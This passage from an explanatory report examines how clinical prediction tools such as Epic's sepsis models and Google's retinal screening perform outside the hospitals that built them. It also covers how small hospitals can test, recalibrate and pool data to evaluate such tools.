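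| Share of encounters with sepsis | Encounters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | 172,929 | 0.72 |
| 4.8% | 34,065 | 0.72 |
| 5.2% | 40,571 | 0.66 |
| 6.5% | 33,958 | 0.60 |
| 7.2% | 54,206 | 0.69 |
| 7.7% | 64,154 | 0.69 |
| 8.2% | 74,963 | 0.70 |
| 12.0% | 233,875 | 0.54 |
| 12.1% | 97,996 | 0.56 |

The model performed below Epic's range at all nine hospitals. Lyons's team found that it did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other illness in very sick people. They suggested that such models might be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. If that is right, the model could rank patients more accurately at a small community hospital than at a large referral centre.

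However, the link with sepsis rates depends mostly on the two hospitals at the bottom of the table. It is weak among the other seven, and two hospitals with nearly the same number of encounters had AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.60. A hospital could not have predicted its own result from its size or its sepsis rate.

### The 2026 meta-analysis of Epic's models

Patel and colleagues searched for every external validation of Epic's predictive models published between January 2018 and August 2025. They found 22 studies with over 2.3 million patients. For the five models with more than one study, the table compares the average AUROC across studies with the AUROC Epic reported.

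| What the model predicts | Average AUROC in outside tests (95% interval) | AUROC reported by Epic |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration on the ward | 0.79 (0.76–0.80) | 0.80 |
| Death, to prompt end-of-life planning | 0.76 (0.67–0.83) | 0.89 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 (0.68–0.73) | 0.73 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) | 0.76–0.83 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 (0.54–0.68) | 0.77 |

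All five averages are below Epic's figures, but by very different amounts. The deterioration index's average was almost the same as Epic's figure. At Hurley Medical Center, a public hospital in Flint, its AUROC was 0.83, the same as at the University of Michigan. The readmission model did slightly better at Duke Raleigh Hospital (0.76) than at Duke's main university hospital (0.72). At JPS Health Network, the public hospital system in Fort Worth, the model for missed appointments had an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with the 0.77 Epic reported.

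Results varied widely around these averages. For every model, at least 93% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Even within the Yale New Haven system, the deterioration index ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals. Hospital managers would be unwise to treat 0.79 as a forecast for their own wards.

The sepsis average relies on very few places, with nine of its 11 results from Lyons's network and two from the University of Michigan. It may well be too low for a typical hospital. When Wong and colleagues ran version 1 in the background at four health systems, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

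### Version 2 and a tool from Duke

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that uses many small decision trees instead of one formula. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own records. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time outside researchers found similar or better figures. Wong and colleagues collected the live scores from 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. They set the cut-off at each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

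| Health system | Hospitals | AUROC | Correct alerts | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | One academic | 0.82 | 13% | 39% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | One academic | 0.85 | 26% | 44% |
| Emory Healthcare | Six academic and community | 0.90 | 25% | 72% |
| MetroHealth | One safety-net | 0.92 | 20% | 60% |

Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site, and its AUROC was highest at the safety-net hospital. Wong and colleagues attribute the safety-net result to the model being better at recognising sepsis in people who arrive with it than in patients who develop it after days in hospital. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern within one hospital group, where the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Many small hospitals send their sickest patients elsewhere, so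 they may keep the kind of patients the model ranks most accurately.

Neither team found that the model ranked patients from minority groups less accurately. In Dutta's study the AUROC was 0.92 for both Black and Hispanic patients and 0.88 for white patients. But for these comparisons both teams used a definition of sepsis that includes only patients whose doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group or hospital, the overlooked cases are not counted and the model looks more accurate than it is.

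The results of Wong's study are less reassuring for a hospital with few resources because all four health systems had retrained the model on their own patients beforehand. The study therefore doesn't show how accurate the model is without retraining. Epic recommends retraining on at least 35,000 patient encounters, which a very small hospital would need years to collect.

The other problem is laboratory speed. In the first hour of a visit, the model is unreliable without the result of a complete blood count, a routine test of the cells in the blood. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a result. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory, 20% at MetroHealth and 30% at Michigan. A hospital with a slow laboratory could have a higher share of such cases, and its published AUROC would not account for them.

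Many hospitals had not yet switched. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used version 1, compared with 95 on version 2.

Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning tool from Duke University Hospital, has also transferred well. The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a test on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, report AUROCs from 0.906 to 0.960 at these sites, a far narrower spread than Lyons found for the first Epic model. Mark Sendak, one of the tool's developers, co-wrote the study, so the hospitals had expert help that an ordinary buyer might not get. Even so, the results are good evidence that a model built at an elite academic hospital can accurately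 rank community patients by sepsis risk.

### Poor ranking and poor calibration

False alarms can come from a model ranking patients poorly by risk as well as from a low rate of disease, and poor ranking largely explains the false alarms at Michigan. Among the visits that Wong and colleagues analysed, sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan (1.8% against 4.1%). The model caught the same share of cases at both, yet 20% of its alerts were correct at MetroHealth, compared with 13% at Michigan.

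At the critical access hospitals in Dutta's study, by contrast, the false alarms came from the rarity of sepsis, which was present in about 0.9% of visits, against 3.9% at the academic hospitals. A model that ranked patients at random would therefore have had a summary score for positive predictive value of about 0.009 at the critical access hospitals and 0.039 at the academic ones. The actual model scored 0.12 and 0.25, or about 13 times the chance score at the critical access hospitals and 6 times at the academic ones.

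Calibration needs a separate check. Dutta and colleagues checked it by treating each score out of 100 as if it were a probability. Across all the hospitals in their group, the average gap between the score and the observed rate of sepsis was about 5 percentage points, which was larger than the average risk, since sepsis occurred in only 2.9% of visits. They judged the calibration relatively poor, even though they had trained the model on their own patients and its AUROC was 0.89.

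Poor calibration may not matter much to a nurse who sees only whether a patient is above the cut-off, if the hospital chose that cut-off from its own data. Most of the studies that Patel and colleagues reviewed gave no calibration figures, so it is largely unknown how often Epic's models are miscalibrated and whether this happens more in poorer hospitals.

### Correct alerts that come too late

A model can also identify the right patient after staff have already done so. Dutta and colleagues cite a second Michigan study of version 1, by Kamran and colleagues, in which the AUROC was 0.62 in the ordinary analysis. The AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers counted only scores from before treatment began. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already acted.

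The same problem affected two public hospitals in Houston that mainly serve people on low incomes. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim et al., 2024) covers 145,885 visits to their emergency departments in 2023, when version 1 of the alert was in use. More than half of the patients were Hispanic and more than a quarter were Black. Sepsis occurred in 5,433 visits, and an alert appeared in 2,253 of these, or 41%. Half of those alerts came after the sepsis had begun, so staff had advance warning in only about a fifth of sepsis cases.

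Ostermayer's team reports a lower sensitivity, 14.7%, for sepsis within six hours of an alert. That calculation counts 1,703 patients who had sepsis outside the six-hour window as patients without sepsis. The team also argues, correctly, that a random alert would have had a similar specificity, but this means little because any alert that appears in only 5% of visits will rarely appear for patients without sepsis. The late warnings are much stronger evidence against the tool. The team thinks that differences between its patients and those in Epic's training data probably contributed to the poor result, but it had no comparison hospital to test this.

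Version 2 seems to give more useful warnings. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores recorded before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or lactate, the AUROC at the four health systems fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In Dutta's study, excluding scores recorded after an order for cultures or antibiotics did not change the AUROC under the same definition of sepsis, but excluding those recorded after the first lactate order reduced it from 0.89 to 0.75. Part of the model's accuracy at those hospitals may therefore depend on doctors already suspecting sepsis enough to order a lactate test.

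### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Google's eye-screening model was accurate, but clinics had trouble using it, and the case is well documented. The model looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness but is treatable if found early. Thailand wanted such a tool because, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), it had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists, half of them in Bangkok, and most patients lived at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually work. On stored photographs from Thailand, the model detected 97% of moderate or worse cases, with a specificity of 96%, according to a summary in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025).

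Google then put the model into working clinics. Confirming a diagnosis could take up to ten weeks there, and Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that the model was supposed to give a result in ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. The main difficulty was that nurses often had to take photographs in poor light, and the software rejected any image below a set quality to avoid mistakes.

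A press account of *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* reports that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses had to tell patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't miss work. This frustrated the nurses when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected image, and some spent time retaking or editing images. Slow internet connections also delayed results because the clinics had to upload each image for analysis.

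On the photographs it accepted, the diabetic retinopathy model gave rural clinics readings at least as good as a specialist's. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of the model on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. For sight-threatening disease, the model's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the same images. Specificity was about 95% for both.

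But the study excluded patients whose eyes the staff could not photograph. It referred 31.5% of patients, some only because their images were ungradable or their eyesight was poor. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that between 8% and 39% of images in the Thai study were rejected. At the upper end of that range, a clinic would send many people on a long journey for an examination the software was meant to spare them.

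The later evidence from India is similar. By 2025 the model had screened more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. Brant and colleagues drew a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites, with 38% of the patients from rural sites, and had US eye specialists regrade the photographs. The model correctly graded 97.0% of severe cases as severe and the other four as moderate. Moderate cases were also referred, so every severe case in a readable photograph was referred to a doctor.

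The software also judged 20.9% of the photographs ungradable, while the specialists could not grade 13.1%. At least 351 patients, or about 8% of the sample, therefore had a photograph that a specialist could have read but the software would not. The software rejected almost a third of the photographs from people over 60. Google could have set a lower quality threshold, but the model would then have graded less clear images and probably made more mistakes. The best threshold depends on how far away the nearest specialist is, so a single threshold is unlikely to suit every clinic.

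These results come from clinics with a strong partner. Aravind, one of India's best-known eye hospital groups, ran the Indian sites. Staff there could take up to three photographs of each eye, then use drops to widen the pupil if none was clear. Many screening programmes have fewer resources. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes field workers with little training who use handheld cameras in camps and public spaces, usually without drops. Using handheld cameras this way reportedly reduces the share of gradable images by about 20%. Brant's sample also includes only images on which three specialists could agree, so it may leave out some of the hardest ones.

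Retinal screening is one task that uses one kind of photograph, so its success is weak evidence that AI for X-rays or CT scans will work in small hospitals. The pneumonia models Zech's team tested had trouble ranking patients by likelihood of pneumonia at new hospitals, whereas the main problem with the retinal model was getting usable images.

### Hospitals missing from the tests

Very few tests of Epic's models took place in hospitals with limited resources. Most of the 22 studies in Patel and colleagues' review come from university hospitals, and three include a public or safety-net institution (Hurley, Denver Health and JPS). Patel and colleagues do not identify any site as a critical access hospital. The separate Houston study and the tests of version 2 add MetroHealth, two county hospitals and the two critical access hospitals in Dutta's study.

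Even these hospitals are imperfect examples. MetroHealth and the Houston hospitals treat many poor patients, but they are large city institutions with Epic's EHR and staff who can extract and analyse its data. The two critical access hospitals are small, but they belong to Mass General Brigham, whose specialists trained the model on patients from the whole group and installed it. They also had so few sepsis cases that the model's true AUROC there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.86 to 0.92. An independent 25-bed hospital with another vendor's EHR would not have that training data or those specialists.

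Published tests may also show better results than unpublished ones. Patel and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results, and their own review left out studies that gave no AUROC. That rule would have excluded the Houston study, one of the few tests of a sepsis alert in a low-income population.

An independent rural hospital might do better or worse than the hospitals in these studies. Its patients might suit version 2 of the sepsis model, because sepsis present on arrival is easier to recognise. But slow laboratory results and late data entry could leave the model with little data in the first hours, when a warning is most valuable. The existing studies can't show which effect is larger, and there is no good reason to assume they cancel out.

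## Checking and adapting a tool with local data

An independent rural hospital can't learn from published tests how a sepsis score will perform on its own wards, so it needs a local evaluation, which is a test on its own patients. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* argues for testing a tool where staff will use it, because a test on other patients can wrongly suggest that the tool works. A good local test needs enough sick patients for a reliable result and people who can analyse their records, and small hospitals are usually short of both.

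### Running a local test

The hospital first runs the tool in "shadow mode", as some English trusts did, without showing staff its alerts. Otherwise, an alert can change the outcome it predicts. If a nurse responds to an alert by getting an infection treated early, and the patient never develops sepsis, the records will show a false alarm. A silent run also tests the live data feed, including the effect of results that arrive late.

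*Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* describes tests of a model that predicts death in hospital. The researchers trained it on 43,180 admissions to one hospital in 2014 and 2015. They tested it on 2018 records from that hospital and two others, then on 5,273 new admissions to the first hospital in 2019. They also wrote a fact sheet for clinicians, like the label on an over-the-counter medicine.

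Next, reviewers compare the scores with confirmed diagnoses. They need to agree beforehand on what counts as a case, and they should read the charts without knowing the scores. They also have to read charts of patients who had no alert, to find cases the tool missed. Suppose a tool flags 120 of 1,000 patients. Reviewers might read all 120 charts and a random 220 of the other 880. If they find two cases among the 220, they can estimate that the tool missed about eight among the 880, though one case more or less in the sample would change that estimate by four.

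*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes an audit of a model at Stanford that identifies hospital patients who may need advance care planning, a conversation about the care they would want if they became much sicker. Clinicians supplied 409 usable judgements about patients, but only 225 remained after the auditors linked them to the model's predictions and to demographic data. The model flagged 85 of these 225 patients. It caught 69% of the 99 whom clinicians had identified, and 80% of its flags were correct.

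The auditors then looked at patient groups separately. Among Hispanic or Latino patients with their race listed as "Other", only 29% of the model's flags were correct. Clinicians had identified just 16% of these patients, compared with 44% of all patients. That lower rate alone would have reduced the share of correct flags to about 50% if the model's sensitivity and specificity had been the same in this group as overall. The rest of the drop could be due to a real fault or to small numbers, so the result doesn't prove that the model treats these patients wrongly.

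Accuracy figures don't reveal every problem with a tool. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) describes a scheduling tool in the EHR at the University of California, San Francisco. The tool predicted which patients would miss an appointment, based partly on ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, and double-booked those patients' slots. If both patients came, each got less time with the clinician. Even a perfectly calibrated version would have put that burden on the groups with the most missed appointments. The health system decided to offer likely no-shows flexible times, video visits and help with transport or childcare.

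With the silent results in hand, the hospital can set its cut-off. If staff would accept up to $R$ false alarms to catch one more case, the tool should alert when a patient's risk is at least

$$\frac{1}{1+R}$$

If a hospital will accept nine false alarms for each true case, the cut-off is a predicted risk of 10%. This rule works only if the predicted risks are well calibrated. For a score that isn't a probability, the hospital can count how many cases each possible cut-off would have caught and how many alerts a day it would have produced, then choose one whose alerts its staff can keep up with.

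The choice of cut-off can mean that an alert misses most cases. *Development, implementation, and impact of an automated early warning and response system* (2014) reports on a sepsis alert that ran silently for three months before it went live in September 2012. At the chosen cut-off, the alert flagged 6% of patients. Of those flagged, 26% later died, moved to intensive care or needed an emergency team, but the alert caught only 16% of all patients who had one of these outcomes. Patients got sepsis care earlier after it went live. Deaths also fell, but the drop could have been due to chance.

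The last step is monitoring, which continues for as long as the tool is in use. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, write that a model can also get worse over time because documentation and clinical practice change. The American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide*, a guide for rural hospitals sponsored by Microsoft, recommends revalidating every AI tool once a year. Revalidation is harder than the original test because staff now act on the alerts and so affect the outcomes. Simple counts can supplement it. For example, a weekly count of scores calculated without a lactate result would soon reveal a broken laboratory code, without any chart review.

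### Recalibration and retraining

A model that ranks patients well but gives the wrong risks needs recalibration, which converts each old risk into a new one:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}$$

The hospital estimates $a$ and $b$ from its own cases. Changing $a$ raises or lowers every patient's risk, and a value of $b$ below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle. If $b$ is 1, the formula multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, as in the correction for a rarer disease.

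The table uses invented figures for two hospitals that test the same model on 1,000 patients each.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Cases predicted | Cases at hospital A | Cases at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 13 | 42 |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 27 | 20 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 28 | 6 |
| All | 1,000 | 140 | 68 | 68 |

The model predicts about twice as many cases as either hospital has. At hospital A, multiplying everyone's odds by 0.4 changes the three predicted risks to 2%, 9% and 29%, which closely match the observed rates. The same correction would bring the predicted total at hospital B close to the observed total, but the predictions would still not be useful, because patients whose original predicted risk was 50% are no more likely to have the disease than those whose risk was 5%. Recalibration with a positive $b$ never changes the order of patients, so AUROC stays the same.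 Hospital B needs to retrain the model, find another one or do without one.

One correction for the whole hospital may also be too crude. At Stanford, clinicians identified 1.5 times as many patients overall as the model's predicted risks implied, but 2.5 times as many among patients in their nineties. Raising everyone's predicted risk to fix the overall total would still leave the oldest patients' predicted risks too low.

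Recalibration needs little data because it estimates only one or two numbers. With 30 cases, a hospital can estimate the overall correction to within 30% to 40%, and with 300 cases to within about 11%. Retraining re-estimates the weight of every input, which is why Epic asks for so many patient encounters. Retraining can also build in local mistakes. If a hospital's doctors tend to overlook sepsis in one group of patients, a model retrained on their diagnoses will also miss it in that group.

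### What a hospital can learn from 30 cases

Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis score silently until it has 30 confirmed cases, and the tool catches 24 of them. The observed sensitivity is 80%, but another 30 patients might well have given a different figure. For an observed sensitivity $s$ and $n$ cases, the approximate 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

With 30 cases, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. The true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 66% or as high as 94%, so the tool might miss a third of cases or very few. With 300 cases, the margin is about 4.5 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many.

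Each of Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals would need nearly three years to reach 300 sepsis cases at the rate Dutta and colleagues recorded, and the vendor might have replaced the model by then.

False alarms are much easier to measure. If the 30 cases came from 1,000 patients, the other 970 are enough to estimate a specificity of 90% to within about 2 percentage points. A small hospital can therefore find out fairly quickly how much extra work a tool will cause, but will remain uncertain for years about how many patients it misses. Staff could easily end up judging the tool only by its false alarms.

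Thirty cases can still expose a very bad tool. If it caught only 15, its estimated sensitivity would be 50%, with a margin of about 18 points either way, which rules out a true sensitivity of 80%. But annual revalidation on 30 cases would protect only weakly against gradual decline. The margin on the difference between two years' results is about 20 points, so a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 65% would probably look like ordinary variation.

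Checking for bias is harder because it divides an already small number of cases into groups. If a fifth of the 30 patients with sepsis belong to a minority group, the hospital has only six cases from that group, and each one changes the group's measured sensitivity by 17 points. Suppose the tool really catches 80% of cases in the majority and 70% in the minority. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, the hospital would need about 200 minority cases and 800 others, or around nine years of cases at one of the two critical access hospitals. Even at Stanford, several comparisons between groups were inconclusive because they involved fewer than ten patients.

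A small hospital that reports "no significant difference" between groups may have too few patients to detect one. It helps to check the margin of error, which is often wide enough to include a large bias.

### How many hospitals test their tools

Paige Nong and colleagues published one of the first national studies of local testing in the January 2025 issue of *Health Affairs*, using the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. Of 2,425 hospitals, 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*).

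Testing was more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a system or built their own models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that Nong's team attributed the link with in-house models to the similar skills needed to build and test a model. About a quarter of hospitals with models used only those from their EHR vendor. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, the team also suggested that some hospitals skip testing because of the cost, because they underestimate the possible harm, or because they think nobody requires it.

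The federal figures for 2024 look far better. ASTP/ONC reports that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested it for accuracy and 74% for bias. Most of this apparent improvement is due to a different definition. The survey asked hospitals whether they had evaluated all, most, some, few or none of their models. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that the federal headline counts hospitals that tested even a few models, while Nong's figures count only those that tested most or all. Many press summaries omitted this difference.

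ASTP/ONC's brief gives both measures for both years, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Share of hospitals with predictive AI that tested | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Any models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Any models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

The stricter 2023 figures nearly match Nong's. MedTech Dive reports that Nong's study included 1,696 hospitals using models, the same number as in the federal analysis, so both describe the same replies. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals doing any testing barely changed, but those that tested covered more of their models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same rise in coverage from the same surveys.

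The size of the rise is less certain. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* also used the 2024 survey but counted 1,752 hospitals as model users, compared with ASTP/ONC's 1,587, because it included some with models outside the EHR. In this larger group, 66% had tested most or all models for accuracy and 53% for bias. A third didn't consistently do any of the survey's three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after installation). Of those hospitals, 28% were already using generative AI. Generative AI is harder to test because there is no single right answer to compare a drafted note with.

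Some hospitals also saw no improvement. ASTP/ONC's breakdown by hospital type appears to use the stricter measure. The rate of accuracy testing stayed at 59% in critical access hospitals while it rose from 63% to 74% in others. It rose from 66% to 76% in system-affiliated hospitals and fell from 44% to 41% in independent ones. Only about 170 independent hospitals with predictive AI replied in 2024, so their decline could be due to chance, but the 35-point gap between them and system-affiliated hospitals is too large for chance to explain.

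A "yes" may not mean that the hospital tested the model itself. As with the 2024 question on generative AI, a small hospital could answer for its whole health system, which might have tested the model only at a large city hospital. For-profit hospitals reported the same rate, 83%, for accuracy and for bias, perhaps because one office in a chain answered for all its hospitals. The kind of test also varies. In Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, 92% of the 25 health system executives interviewed said they evaluate outside AI tools before using them. Some ran formal test cases with the vendor, and others ran only a limited pilot.

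Many of the hospitals that did not report testing didn't know whether they had tested their models. In 2024, 15% of hospitals with predictive AI answered "don't know" about testing for accuracy, and 21% did about testing for bias, which leaves about 3% and 5% that said they had tested none. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1% to 17% in a year. A change in the questionnaire might explain part of the rise, but a hospital that can't name a model's developer is unlikely to have tested the model properly.

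### Pooling cases across hospitals

Ten hospitals with 30 cases each have 300 in total, enough for a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points. They can combine their results without sharing patient records if each runs the same program on its own data and sends back only four counts for each patient group: correct alerts, false alerts, missed cases and patients correctly not flagged. Ten hospitals the size of Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals could collect the 1,000 cases needed for a bias check in under a year, instead of the nine years one would need alone.

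Hospitals that pool their data must first agree on a definition of sepsis and match their data to it. Even then, the pooled result can hide a failure at one hospital. If a tool catches 85% of cases at nine hospitals and 35% at the tenth, the pooled sensitivity is still 80%. Thirty cases from the tenth hospital would be enough to distinguish a sensitivity of 35% from the others' 85%, but not 70%. Pooling works best among similar hospitals, such as small rural ones with the same EHR and similar laboratory hours.

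Federated learning goes further and trains a shared model without moving the records. A central server sends the current model to every hospital. Each hospital adjusts the model's weights using its own patients and returns the new weights, and the server averages them and starts another round. In the usual method, a hospital with $n_k$ of the network's $n$ records contributes in proportion to its size:

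$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,w_k$$

When federated learning averages model weights by number of records, a hospital with 2,000 records in a network of a million contributes 0.2% of the average. The shared model may work well for the large hospitals but poorly for the small one, which would still have to test it and perhaps recalibrate it. Taking part also requires clean, matched data, computing power and someone to run the training. Federated learning eases the legal and privacy obstacles to sharing data, though the weights each hospital returns can reveal some information about patients. It does little for a hospital that can't get its data into usable form, and pooled testing is a more realistic way for most small hospitals to start.

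In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable*, Nigam Shah argues that hospitals should stop looking for one model that works everywhere. He wants them to share "recipes", such as playbooks and software notebooks, that each hospital can use to train and evaluate its own model. Recipes would spare a hospital from designing its own method, but a hospital with 30 cases would still have only those 30 for training and evaluation.

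### Support networks

A hospital without a data analyst could borrow one. The Health AI Partnership, a collaborative in which Duke University's health system has a leading role, proposes a "hub-and-spoke" network for this. Hubs such as large health systems, universities, vendors and law firms would help community hospitals and clinics choose tools, test them locally and monitor them. *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* compares the partnership's earlier work to telestroke programmes, through which stroke centres share their expertise with rural regions.

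The pilot is small: Gulamali and colleagues describe five sites, four of them health centres and only one a community hospital. Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’* reports that the sites get a 12-month programme that includes monthly office hours with the Mayo Clinic and the law firm DLA Piper, and check-ins with mentors from Kaiser Permanente. One site, North Country HealthCare in Arizona, was preparing to try an AI scribe. An independent evaluation was still under way when Gulamali and colleagues' article came out in October 2025. By July 2026, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (2026) described the network and a technical assistance programme as established.

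The main evidence for the hub model so far is a US government programme that, from 2010, paid for regional centres to help small practices install EHRs. By 2014, 89% of participants had adopted all or part of an EHR, compared with 58% of non-participants. Practices that signed up were probably keener to begin with, so the centres may not have caused the whole difference. Adopting an EHR is also easier than testing a tool accurately. Many of the article's co-authors work for organisations that would act as hubs, including Duke, the Mayo Clinic and DLA Piper, so they have an interest in the model's success.

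Even so, their argument about timing is sensible. If the law required every hospital to validate its AI before anyone offered help, hospitals without analysts would have to give up their tools. A network can supply the skills these hospitals lack, and it could also supply the missing cases if it organised pooled tests among its members.

### A six-variable sepsis screen

Augusta Health, an independent 255-bed hospital in Fishersville, Virginia, built its own sepsis model. *Implementation of an Automated Sepsis Screening Tool in a Community Hospital Setting* (2021) reports that the team used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to weight six variables based on records of 10,792 hospitalisations, including 339 with sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.857.

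Siwicki's *Augusta Health has saved 282 lives with AI-infused sepsis early warning system* describes a system that uses four standard warning signs: temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count. The hospital's data scientist, Penny Cooper, added average arterial pressure and the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure. These additions raised the AUROC by 0.07. Every hour, a program collects these values for all inpatients, calculates a score and alerts nurses on their communication devices if the score passes the cut-off. The staff built the system with ordinary database software.

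A simple model suits a hospital of this size because it has few weights to estimate. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases per variable, and Augusta had 56. Staff can also see why a score is high, and any hospital that takes these measurements regularly can supply the inputs. A hospital with 30 cases would have only five per variable, so it would do better to recalibrate Augusta's formula than to fit its own.

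The accuracy figure is less precise than it looks. The published 95% interval is 0.850 to 0.863, but a standard formula for 339 cases gives roughly 0.83 to 0.88. The team may have treated several readings from each patient as independent. Nguyen and colleagues report that the hospital also validated the model on a separate set of patients, which makes the result more credible.

The claim about lives saved is much weaker. Augusta Health compared its sepsis death rate of 4.8% with a statewide rate of 13.2% from 2016, and calculated 282 lives saved by subtracting actual deaths from expected ones. The hospital had other sepsis programmes at the time. It set up a sepsis task force in 2015 and began automated screening in its emergency department in May 2016 (American Hospital Association, 2018). Better screening also finds milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no extra patient survives.

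Augusta did all this without belonging to a hospital system, so independence alone doesn't prevent a hospital from building a useful tool. But Augusta had a data scientist on staff and ten times as many beds as a critical access hospital is allowed to have.

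## Whether uneven use of AI widens gaps in patients' health

Unequal access to AI widens gaps in patients' health only if the tool helps the patients it reaches and the group that was already healthier gains more from it. Graetz, who co-wrote the study of AI scribes in hospitals that use Epic, says in a statement from Emory University that unequal access could widen disparities if scribes prove effective at reducing burnout and improving care.

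### From a gap in use to a gap in deaths

Suppose that 10% of the patients in group A die and 12% of those in group B. A tool cuts the risk of death by 10% for each patient whose care involves it, and it reaches 80% of group A and 50% of group B. (These match the 2024 rates of predictive AI use in US critical access hospitals and in other hospitals. The other figures are invented.)

Group A's death rate falls by 8%, from 10% to 9.2%, and Group B's falls by 5%, from 12% to 11.4%. The gap between them still grows, from 2.0 to 2.2 percentage points. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

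| Scenario | Deaths in A | Deaths in B | Gap in points | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10.0% | 12.0% | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| Same benefit for both groups | 9.2% | 11.4% | 2.2 | 1.24 |
| Half the benefit for B | 9.2% | 11.7% | 2.5 | 1.27 |
| Double the benefit for B | 9.2% | 10.8% | 1.6 | 1.17 |
| Same benefit, 80% uptake in both | 9.2% | 11.0% | 1.8 | 1.20 |
| Tool raises deaths by 10% | 10.8% | 12.6% | 1.8 | 1.17 |

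Group B's benefit might be half as large if its hospitals have slow laboratories or a badly chosen cut-off, or twice as large if they have no specialist who would have caught the problem anyway. A narrower gap is not always an improvement, since the gap in the last row shrinks only because a harmful tool reaches more of group A.

In general, let $m$ be a group's death rate without AI, $u$ the share of its patients the tool reaches, and $e$ the fraction by which the tool cuts their risk. The gap in percentage points widens when

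$$m_A\,u_A\,e_A > m_B\,u_B\,e_B$$

Each side of the comparison is the drop in one group's death rate. Group A's rate drops by 0.8 points. To match that, group B needs a benefit of 13.3% instead of 10%, or an uptake of 67% instead of 50%. Group B can match group A's drop at a lower uptake because it has more deaths to prevent.

The $u$ in this formula is a share of patients, and surveys of hospitals can overstate it because some patients at hospitals with AI don't use it. *AI-assisted hierarchical primary care and health equity among older adults*, a study from Guangdong, China, found that 21% of participants at institutions with AI reported not using it. People who use the AI may also be more motivated or have more help from their families, which makes it hard to tell how much the AI contributes.

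### Whether the tools save lives

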